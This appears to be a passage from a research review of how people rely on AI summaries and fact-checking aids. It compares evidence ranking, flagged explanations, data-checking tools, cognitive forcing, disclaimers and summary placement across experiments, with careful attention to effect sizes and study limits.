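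People may also remember their mistakes. The self-searchers got more than a quarter of the original claims wrong and never found out which. If producing an answer makes it easier to remember, people could remember a wrong verdict they worked hard to reach for longer than one they read in a summary. None of these experiments tested that.

Rani and colleagues report a pattern that seems to support the theory. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate during the chat but more accurate on new fakes afterwards. The correlation with later accuracy was modest (0.29) and only just statistically significant, and because the researchers examined many features of the conversations, it could be due to chance. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the chat, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may simply have been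 asked more of them.

Using AI doesn't always remove the effort. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use AI, web search or both, and told all of them to verify what they found. The students with both tools devoted the most attention to source evidence and did best on a similar new task. They still had the tools for that task, though, so the experiment didn't test what they could do alone.

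Broader research on education is more favorable to AI than these experiments on checking and searching. *The calculator analogy* cites four reviews from 2025 that link using language models to moderate or large gains in achievement, though with important caveats. By contrast, *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but scored lower on tests than students who used traditional methods. The effect probably depends largely on whether students use AI to practise or to get an answer.

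### How often people have to manage alone

Using summaries could still be the better policy even if the self-searchers' advantage is real and lasting. Suppose one person uses a summary whenever one is available, another always searches, and both perform like the corresponding groups in the *Althea* experiment. The summary reader is 10.8 points more accurate when the tool is available (84.0% against 73.2%) and 16.3 points less accurate when it isn't (60.8% against 77.1%). The summary reader therefore does better overall if the tool is available for more than about 60% of the claims they check (16.3 / (10.8 + 16.3)).

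Most people with a phone can get a summary far more often than that. But the 84.0% comes from claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated, and the tool could look up those ratings. It would probably be wrong more often about a new rumor, and readers would have to find the error without having practised how.

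## Designs that make the evidence easier to check

Readers who skip the sources are often making a sensible choice about their time, so urging them to check may achieve little. Designs can instead make checking quicker. Evidence-only assistance picks out quotations, and Warren and colleagues placed the documents beside the verdict. They note that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside pages. Newer designs put the evidence in a useful order, mark the doubtful parts of an explanation or let readers test a figure against the data. Early results are promising, but most come from very small groups or from AI models used in place of readers.

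### Putting the decisive passages first

A tool that selects evidence may show too little and leave out the passage that settles the claim, or show too much and make the reader go through repetition. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proposes evidence ranking instead. The tool keeps every passage but orders them so that readers can stop as soon as they have enough to settle the claim.

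One example is the claim that "Telos" was an album by a band formed in New York City. Two sentences of evidence name the band as Forevermore, and a third gives Indianapolis as the place where it formed. A reader needs the third sentence and either of the first two to check the claim. A tool that scores each sentence separately may rank the two that name the band above the third, since both match the claim well.

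The method that worked best builds the list one sentence at a time. An AI model first picks the sentence that bears most directly on the claim. It then picks the sentence that adds most to the claim and the sentences already chosen, and repeats this step until all the sentences are ordered. A repeated fact should drop down the list because it adds nothing new.

Alt and colleagues score each list by how many unnecessary sentences the reader has to get through. If the reader has seen enough after *m* sentences, and the best possible order would have needed only *b*, the score is

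1 / (*m* − *b* + 1)

A perfect ordering of the sentences scores 1, and one unnecessary sentence lowers the score to 0.5. On 1,000 claims, GPT-4o averaged 0.69 when it ordered the whole list at once and 0.75 when it worked one sentence at a time. The second method averaged 0.94 on claims that one sentence could settle, but only 0.51 on those that needed three or more. Every method tested sometimes left the reader with ten or more sentences to read. On half of the claims, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, scored 0.88 compared with GPT-4o's 0.83, and newer models may do better still.

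Five computer science students then judged 100 claims. Each claim appeared once with ranked evidence and once with a set of evidence selected by an AI. The students saw the ranked evidence one sentence at a time, clicking for the next. They saw the selected set all at once and could not ask for more.

| | Ranked evidence | Selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong | 1% | 3% |
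| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read per claim | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Claims on which students read more than they needed | 10% | 35% |

The 20-point difference in success rates is too large to be explained by chance across 100 claims, but 18 of those points come from claims that students left undecided. When they decided, they were right 99% of the time with ranked evidence and 96% with selected evidence. The study therefore mostly shows the value of being able to ask for another sentence. Researchers would have to give readers of the selected set a button that shows the rest of the evidence to measure the effect of ranking alone.

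The saving in reading is also uncertain. The selected sentences all appeared together, so the figure of 3.85 probably counts what was on the screen, though students may have stopped reading before the end. The five participants were all students at the researchers' own university, so their results are weak evidence of how other people would use the tool.

### When stopping early is safe

Evidence ranking encourages people to stop reading once they feel they know enough, a habit that worries critics of summaries. In this study it did no harm. A claim needed 1.88 sentences of evidence on average. Students read 0.6 more than that before deciding, and they made one wrong decision in 100.

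However, readers could stop checking these claims early with unusually little risk. Alt and colleagues left out claims without enough evidence to settle them, and they found no contradictions in the samples of marked evidence they inspected. Once a reader had seen enough to support or refute a claim, the rest of the list was unlikely to change the answer.

The evidence on real claims is often mixed. A ranked list for the windmill claim could put the remark about badly placed windmills first and the part about good sites further down. A reader who stopped at the first remark would reach the wrong verdict and have a genuine quotation to support it. In the experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, people who read only one side felt as well informed as those who read both, so this reader would not feel that they had read too little.

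Reading less is therefore an advantage when all the evidence agrees, as it usually does for dates, places and other simple facts. When the evidence conflicts, the order in which it appears can influence the reader much as a verdict would. Alt and colleagues suggest testing claims with evidence on both sides in future work. Until someone does, the 94% applies only to claims with a clear answer somewhere in the list.

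### Explanations that let errors show

Many readers don't read the source passages and instead judge an answer by the AI's stated reasons. Good reasons should make a wrong answer easier to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it.

A rater sees a question and an AI's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. A rater then judges the same answer with the AI's reasons attached. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was correct. They calculate how often the second judgement is correct in each group, and average the four figures.

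Suppose that, with the reasons attached, raters judge correctly

- 95% of the right answers they had already accepted,
- 70% of the right answers they had doubted,
- 80% of the wrong answers they had already spotted, and
- 35% of the wrong answers they had believed.

The score is the average, 0.70. Raters who accept everything score 1 in the first two groups and 0 in the others, so they average 0.5, the same as guessing. Their ordinary accuracy would still be high whenever the AI was usually right, despite their overreliance.

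The method needs thousands of judgements, so Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters. To check whether the models' ratings matched people's, they asked 19 undergraduates to rate answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, which is moderate, though they call it high. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the AI's reasons and 80.9% with them. The drop could be due to chance, but the reasons evidently didn't help much.

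The researchers then tested seven AI models on questions from five standard collections, two of mathematics and three of factual knowledge. The most accurate models tended to score lowest on error verifiability, and they trailed the other models most on wrong answers. One small model became 56 percentage points more accurate at school arithmetic between its first and last training stages, but the reasons it gave became only slightly more useful for spotting errors. Scores on wrong answers that had fooled raters fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after a stage that trained the model on preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes all answers more fluent, including the wrong ones.

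A simpler explanation for part of this pattern may be that a strong model makes its mistakes on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to spot them. Sorting answers by the first judgement corrects for some of this, but probably not all. The researchers propose comparing identical reasons across models, which would help separate the two effects.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the reasons from three small models to see what would raise the score. They left the answers unchanged.

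Changing the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler language all lowered the scores on school arithmetic, by up to 0.08, and had mixed effects elsewhere. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the path helped people because it made a wrong turn visible. Tidier prose doesn't make false statements stand out in the same way.

Adding doubtful wording to the model's lowest-confidence answers also did little. Adding it to every answer worked about as well, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

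Two methods worked, and both added information that the original reasons lacked. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the reasons to point out where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 but did not reliably help with factual questions. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each statement separately, and the rewritten reasons flagged any that it rated false or impossible to verify. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

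These gains are modest on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and they come from the AI raters, not people. In the factual method, the reader also depends on a second AI's judgement of each statement. If that AI misses an error, the lack of a flag may make the false statement look safe. Still, a flag gives the reader one sentence to look up instead of a whole summary. The red marks that Spatharioti and colleagues put on doubtful numbers worked similarly and did get people to check.

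### Testing a figure against the data

Readers can check some claims only by doing calculations on a dataset. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that opens beside an article and offers four tools for checking such claims. An automatic check runs the calculation, draws a chart and gives a verdict. A chat tool answers questions and can search the web. The other two tools, which use no AI, let readers sort and filter the data in a table or build their own charts.

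The researchers wrote an article about the film industry from data on 1,724 films and planted six claims in it. Three were accurate, two were misleading, and the data could not settle the last. They watched 22 people check claims for about half an hour each, recorded every click and asked them to think aloud. Participants combined the tools in three main ways:

- Nine usually started with the AI and confirmed its answer with a chart or the table.
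- Six usually started with the data and used the AI to fill gaps or confirm what they had found.
- Four ran the AI and their own analysis side by side and compared the results.

People often changed their approach from one claim to the next. One participant started with the AI but switched to charts after the automatic check gave a wrong verdict. On 55 occasions, someone opened the chart builder after the automatic check had finished. These participants did not treat the AI's verdict as final, but their own verdicts were only slightly better than the AI's. The table shows how often the participants and the AI agreed with the researchers on the planted claims.

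| Type of claim | Verdicts compared | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Participants missed nearly half of the misleading claims even though they had the data. Most of the mistakes concerned one claim, which correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating but concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A chart of the ratings would confirm the figure, and a reader might stop there without questioning the conclusion. Ten participants treated a chart they had built themselves as decisive. Participants' average confidence across all their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7.

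An exploratory study like this can show what people do when they have several tools, including behavior that a fixed experiment would rule out, such as switching methods halfway through. Participants' comments also help to explain their choices. However, the study cannot show how common each approach is. Nine out of 22 is 41%, but with so few people the true share among similar readers could be from about 23% to 61%. The study also can't show that charts make people more accurate, because everyone had all four tools and there was no comparison group. The four-verdict advantage over the automatic check could easily be due to chance.

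The participants were also unusually well prepared. The researchers recruited them through universities and research groups, and the participants rated their own experience with charts at 5.7 out of 7 on average. One participant still found building charts too much mental effort. Readers who feel the same may fall back on the AI's verdict, although they most need another way to check it.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

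Professional fact-checkers already use AI, mostly as an assistant. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organizations in 71 countries. More than half (53.3%) had built AI tools into their work, and 77.4% used AI for research or gathering information. Most (73%) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% expected it to play a leading one. "Research" could mean finding documents or reading summaries of them, so we can't tell from the survey how often professionals see a summary first. They have reason to look for shortcuts, because 38.3% of the organizations cut full-time staff in 2025.

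Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, asked ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents what they need from such tools. The interviews took place in mid-2024. Some of the ten used ChatGPT to summarize evidence or extract it from long files, but six described bad experiences when they asked chatbots to find evidence. Most doubted that a tool could reach a reliable verdict. They wanted tools to provide

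- primary sources, such as court documents and official data, instead of news reports about them,
- the exact passage, video frame or stretch of audio behind a verdict,
- the search terms the tool used, the sources it checked and its reasons for choosing the evidence,
- the reasons for any uncertainty, and
- a note of what information is missing, so that they can ask an expert.

Several fact-checkers found confidence scores unhelpful. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" They also wanted to be able to publish every step so that readers could repeat the check, and some used only free tools for that reason.

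People who assess drug research have needs similar to those of fact-checkers. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), participants found it hard to judge AI summaries that did not link each statement to a passage in the source. Several checked the AI's claims against the original papers after finding invented publications and wrong citations. AI sped up parts of the participants' work but gave them more to verify.

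A design that meets these requests would be acceptable to professionals but may not reduce errors. Warren and colleagues later tested uncertainty explanations that gave reasons for doubt, much as the interviewees had asked, but these did not clearly improve people's decisions. The participants were crowd workers, and professionals might use the same explanations better. However, *Show Me the Work* cites a study in which written explanations helped members of the public identify false information but did not help journalists.

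Experts may benefit more from tools that save them time. In *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), a data scientist at Full Fact says that fact-checkers are already expert journalists, so the best help is to get them to the evidence faster. This fits the later result from Jain and colleagues that evidence-only assistance no longer clearly improved practised workers' accuracy. But none of these studies measured how much time such a tool saves in a newsroom, or whether people under deadline pressure would still open the evidence.

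### The search behind the evidence

A reader who sees only the evidence a tool chose can check how the tool interpreted that evidence, but not how well it searched. Evidence ranking has this limit because it orders sentences that someone has already gathered. In the study by Si and colleagues, the paragraphs sometimes lacked evidence that readers needed. Ranking could not have supplied that evidence, and the right response might have been "can't decide", which Alt and colleagues counted as a failure. FYI avoided the problem by giving people the whole dataset, but few claims come with a dataset.

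Checking whether the tool read a source correctly can even lead readers to trust a bad source more than they should. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) describes a claim about guns for which an AI model used an inauthentic source as evidence. Professional fact-checkers cited the same source only as an example of where the claim was spreading. A reader who opened the source to check the AI's quotation could have found it accurate and become more convinced.

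A one-sided selection of evidence is even harder to detect. One person who assessed drug research worried that AI might make animal results seem more relevant to humans than the studies justified. Each citation could be accurate even if the overall picture was wrong, and only an expert would notice.

A list of the tool's search terms and sources, which the professionals requested, would show readers where to begin their own search. If readers saw that the tool had searched only for a story's own headline, which Aslett and colleagues found risky, they would know to try different words.

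## Designs that make readers judge for themselves

Making evidence easier to check helps only the readers who look at it. Other designs change when or how people see the AI's answer, to get them to think for themselves before accepting it. The best known is cognitive forcing, which undid almost half of the harm from wrong advice in an early experiment. Later tests on AI-written text and news claims have been much less encouraging. These designs can also make people reject good advice, which does more harm as tools improve.

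### Answering first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to pause or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it for AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient that mattered. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to do one of three things:

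- decide first, then see the suggestion and keep or change their answer,
- wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image, or
- click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the forcing groups and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing reduced how often people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. They followed its complete wrong answer, including the replacement, 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

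A button that shows the AI's advice only on request may do less to make people judge for themselves when they have no idea of the answer. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could choose whether to ask for the AI's advice usually did.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Later studies often repeat this claim, but the evidence for it is weak. Average trust in the AI was 3.7 out of 5 with forcing and 3.9 without it, and ratings of wanting to use the system often were 3.6 with forcing and 3.8 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mostly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This would happen under any design if people who trust the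 AI more also follow more of its advice.

Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete answers that were correct rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, 21 points for the first and 17 for the second.

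### Tests on AI-written text

Choosing ingredients from a photograph is very different from reading a summary. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) used a task more like reading a summary. The researchers asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about subjects such as vacation and air travel. For each question, participants had a company document, typically about 550 words long, and an AI's draft answer. Four of the eight drafts contained false information. On some questions, participants had to write their own answer before seeing the draft, read the document first, or work with passages the software had highlighted.

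With the document in front of them, people used text from 92% of the accurate drafts but only 13% of the false ones. Their answers were still worse when the draft was false, averaging 4.3 on a six-question quality check, compared with 5.8 when it was accurate. None of the three designs significantly reduced this gap, though with about 11 people per design, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

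Writing an answer before seeing the AI's draft had an unexpected drawback. Some people wrote a correct answer, then added the AI's draft to it even though the two contradicted each other. A fact-checker who did the same with a summary would end up with a correct finding and a false one in the same paragraph.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested asking people questions about the AI's reasoning instead. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second had to consider how the result would differ if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

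People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who considered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, links looking for assumptions to lower accuracy, which seems to contradict the raw result. But its other effects also run opposite to the raw figures, so it may have counted mistakes instead of correct responses. If so, it would favor looking for assumptions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that considered them did worst.

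Forcing designs have also failed in professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

### A test on news claims

Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis, had 70 people judge whether 25 short news items were true. They judged each item alone and then again, usually after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong on 40% of the items. The verdict appeared in one of four formats:

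- on its own,
- with the words that most influenced the AI highlighted,
- with those highlights revealed gradually, or
- with gradual highlights and an added "boundary cue", which Yao expected to make people less willing to follow wrong advice.

No format was reliably better than the others. Final accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 73.1% with the AI, compared with 73.4% without it. People spent longer looking at the gradual formats than at the verdict alone (a median of 7.8 to 8.8 seconds, compared with 2.6), with no clear benefit.

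The thesis also shows that answering first may give people little protection from the AI's errors. Yao's figures imply that, on items the AI got wrong, people were right 69% of the time before they saw its verdict and 42% afterwards. They gave up about four in ten of their correct answers. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse if they hadn't.

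### When people also reject good advice

A design that makes people suspicious of an AI can make them reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, advice with the model's less certain words marked in red or pink, or hints that left out the answer.

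The table shows how often people made a good decision with and without each remedy. For the logic questions, a good decision means rejecting wrong advice or switching to right advice, counting only cases where the person and the AI had disagreed. For the meals, it means picking the right ingredient to remove, and for the news items, it means judging the item correctly. The 72% and 67% are estimates from overall averages.

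| Remedy | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Helps if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing, meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 8% → 27% | 72% → 67% | 21% of the time |
| Hints only, logic (Bo and colleagues) | 44% → 63% | 66% → 58% | 30% |
| Marked words, logic (Bo and colleagues) | 44% → 62% | 66% → 52% | 44% |
| Added cue, news (Yao) | 41% → 48% | 94% → 88% | 51% |
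| Disclaimer, logic (Bo and colleagues) | 44% → 56% | 66% → 71% | any rate |

The thresholds in the last column are calculated from the other two columns. If a remedy raises accuracy by *a* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *b* points when the AI is right, it helps overall only when the AI's error rate exceeds *b* / (*a* + *b*). In the meal experiment, forcing gained 19 points and lost about five, so the threshold is 5/24, or 21%. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points. The thresholds are rough because none of the losses on right advice is clearly larger than chance would produce.

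For the logic questions, the relevant rate is how often the AI is wrong when it disagrees with the reader, which is higher than its overall error rate. Suppose a reader is right on 75% of true-or-false claims, a summary is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 30 claims in 100, and the summary will be wrong on 7.5 of those 30, or 25%. At that rate, marking uncertain words would lead to about six more bad decisions for every 100 disagreements, and giving only hints would lead to about one more.

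Only the disclaimer improved both kinds of decision, and the evidence for it is weak. The combined improvement was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and it was one of 36 comparisons, among which one or two such results would be expected by chance. The improvement did not appear when people estimated the contents of the jars.

Hints had a clearer effect on those estimates, but they made people less likely to use good advice as well as bad. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. People had to finish the calculation themselves to find out what the AI recommended, and many apparently didn't.

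Bo and colleagues also found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice.

### Reading the summary after the evidence

Instead of adding a task, a website can move the summary so that readers see the evidence first. Two recent experiments tested the effect of order and position, but neither used a fact-checking task. They measured opinions, which have no right answer, so they can show how much a summary influences people but not whether it causes errors.

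In *First Impressions*, an experiment on shopping, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then saw either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they often conflicted.

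The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, compared with 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews, so reading the reviews second could still correct a first impression. But everyone in the experiment had to read both, and a shopper who reads only the summary would not get that correction.

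Disagreement between the summary and reviews also made people slightly less satisfied with what they knew. Their comments suggested that they felt they had enough information in 89% of cases when the two agreed and 81% when they disagreed. Seeing a disagreement may therefore prompt some people to look further.

People often seemed unaware of the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. This comparison was unplanned, and it treats "helpful" as meaning "influential". Someone could be swayed by a summary and still reasonably find the reviews more helpful because they gave details or corrected it. Participants also tended to rank a source higher when it had changed their rating more, so they had some sense of what had influenced them.

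Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of an AI summary's position on a search page. Their team is different from the Xu team that audited Google's summaries. The 2,004 participants saw mock search results about disputed health issues, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle or absent. The summary emphasized either benefits or harms.

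Summaries shifted people's attitudes towards the view the summaries presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. They also influenced what people intended to do and which policies they supported, mainly when they emphasized harms. Placing the summary at the top instead of in the middle increased its effect on attitudes but did not clearly change its effect on intentions or policy support. Assuming similar numbers of participants saw each placement, attitudes shifted by about 0.33 standard deviations with the summary at the top and 0.19 with it in the middle. Moving a summary down the page would therefore reduce its effect on attitudes but not eliminate it.

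Putting the summary in the middle of a page is also a weaker test of whether order matters than the shopping experiment, because people can skip straight to the summary. To ensure that readers see the evidence first, a tool would have to hide the summary until they had opened some of it, which would bring back the delays of cognitive forcing.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table lists these designs and others that researchers have tested on AI advice. The last column is a judgement about how well the results would apply to someone checking a claim.

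| Remedy | What it changes | Cost in time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | People sometimes reject more wrong advice | Almost none | Weak, with one favorable result and several failures |
| Marking doubtful words or numbers | People check or distrust the marked parts | A little longer to read, plus any checking | Mixed, and dependent on where the marks fall |
| Explaining why the AI is uncertain | No clear change in decisions | More text to read | Weak, from one main experiment |
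| Explanations for both sides | People accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones | About twice the text | Moderate, from several small experiments |
| Payment for accuracy | People reject more wrong advice but often stay confident | People tend to work more slowly | Moderate, but hard to apply outside experiments |
| Cognitive forcing | People sometimes follow fewer wrong answers | From a click to 30 seconds or more | Mixed, and weak for claims |
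| Evidence before the summary | The summary has less influence | The time it takes to read the evidence | Good for opinions, untested for accuracy |

Marking doubtful details helps most when the marks fall on the errors and the reader can act on them. The red marks in the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues met both conditions. On the logic questions, the marks reflected how predictable each word was to the model, which doesn't necessarily show whether the argument was sound. People had no way to resolve the doubts the marks raised. Those who saw the marks also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it unmarked.

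Two-sided explanations have the most consistent record. But based on the figures from Si and colleagues, they would be better than one-sided explanations only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time, and few people would choose to use a tool with that error rate.

People can reject more bad advice when they have a reason to, such as a bonus for being right, although bonuses did not prevent overreliance in the study by Jain and colleagues. Readers at home get no such bonus. If a newsroom tracked its errors and told staff about them, the staff might have a similar reason to be careful, as well as the feedback that most readers lack.

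General warnings are the easiest remedy to add, which probably explains why chatbots already carry them. Repeated warnings did not prevent overreliance in that study either, and telling people that an AI had written a summary did not protect their memory of a car crash. Bo and colleagues got their favorable result from people who saw the disclaimer on four questions in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues point out that users learn to ignore warnings that turn out to be unnecessary. They suggest showing warnings only when errors are particularly likely, which would require a way to identify when the tool is likely to be wrong.
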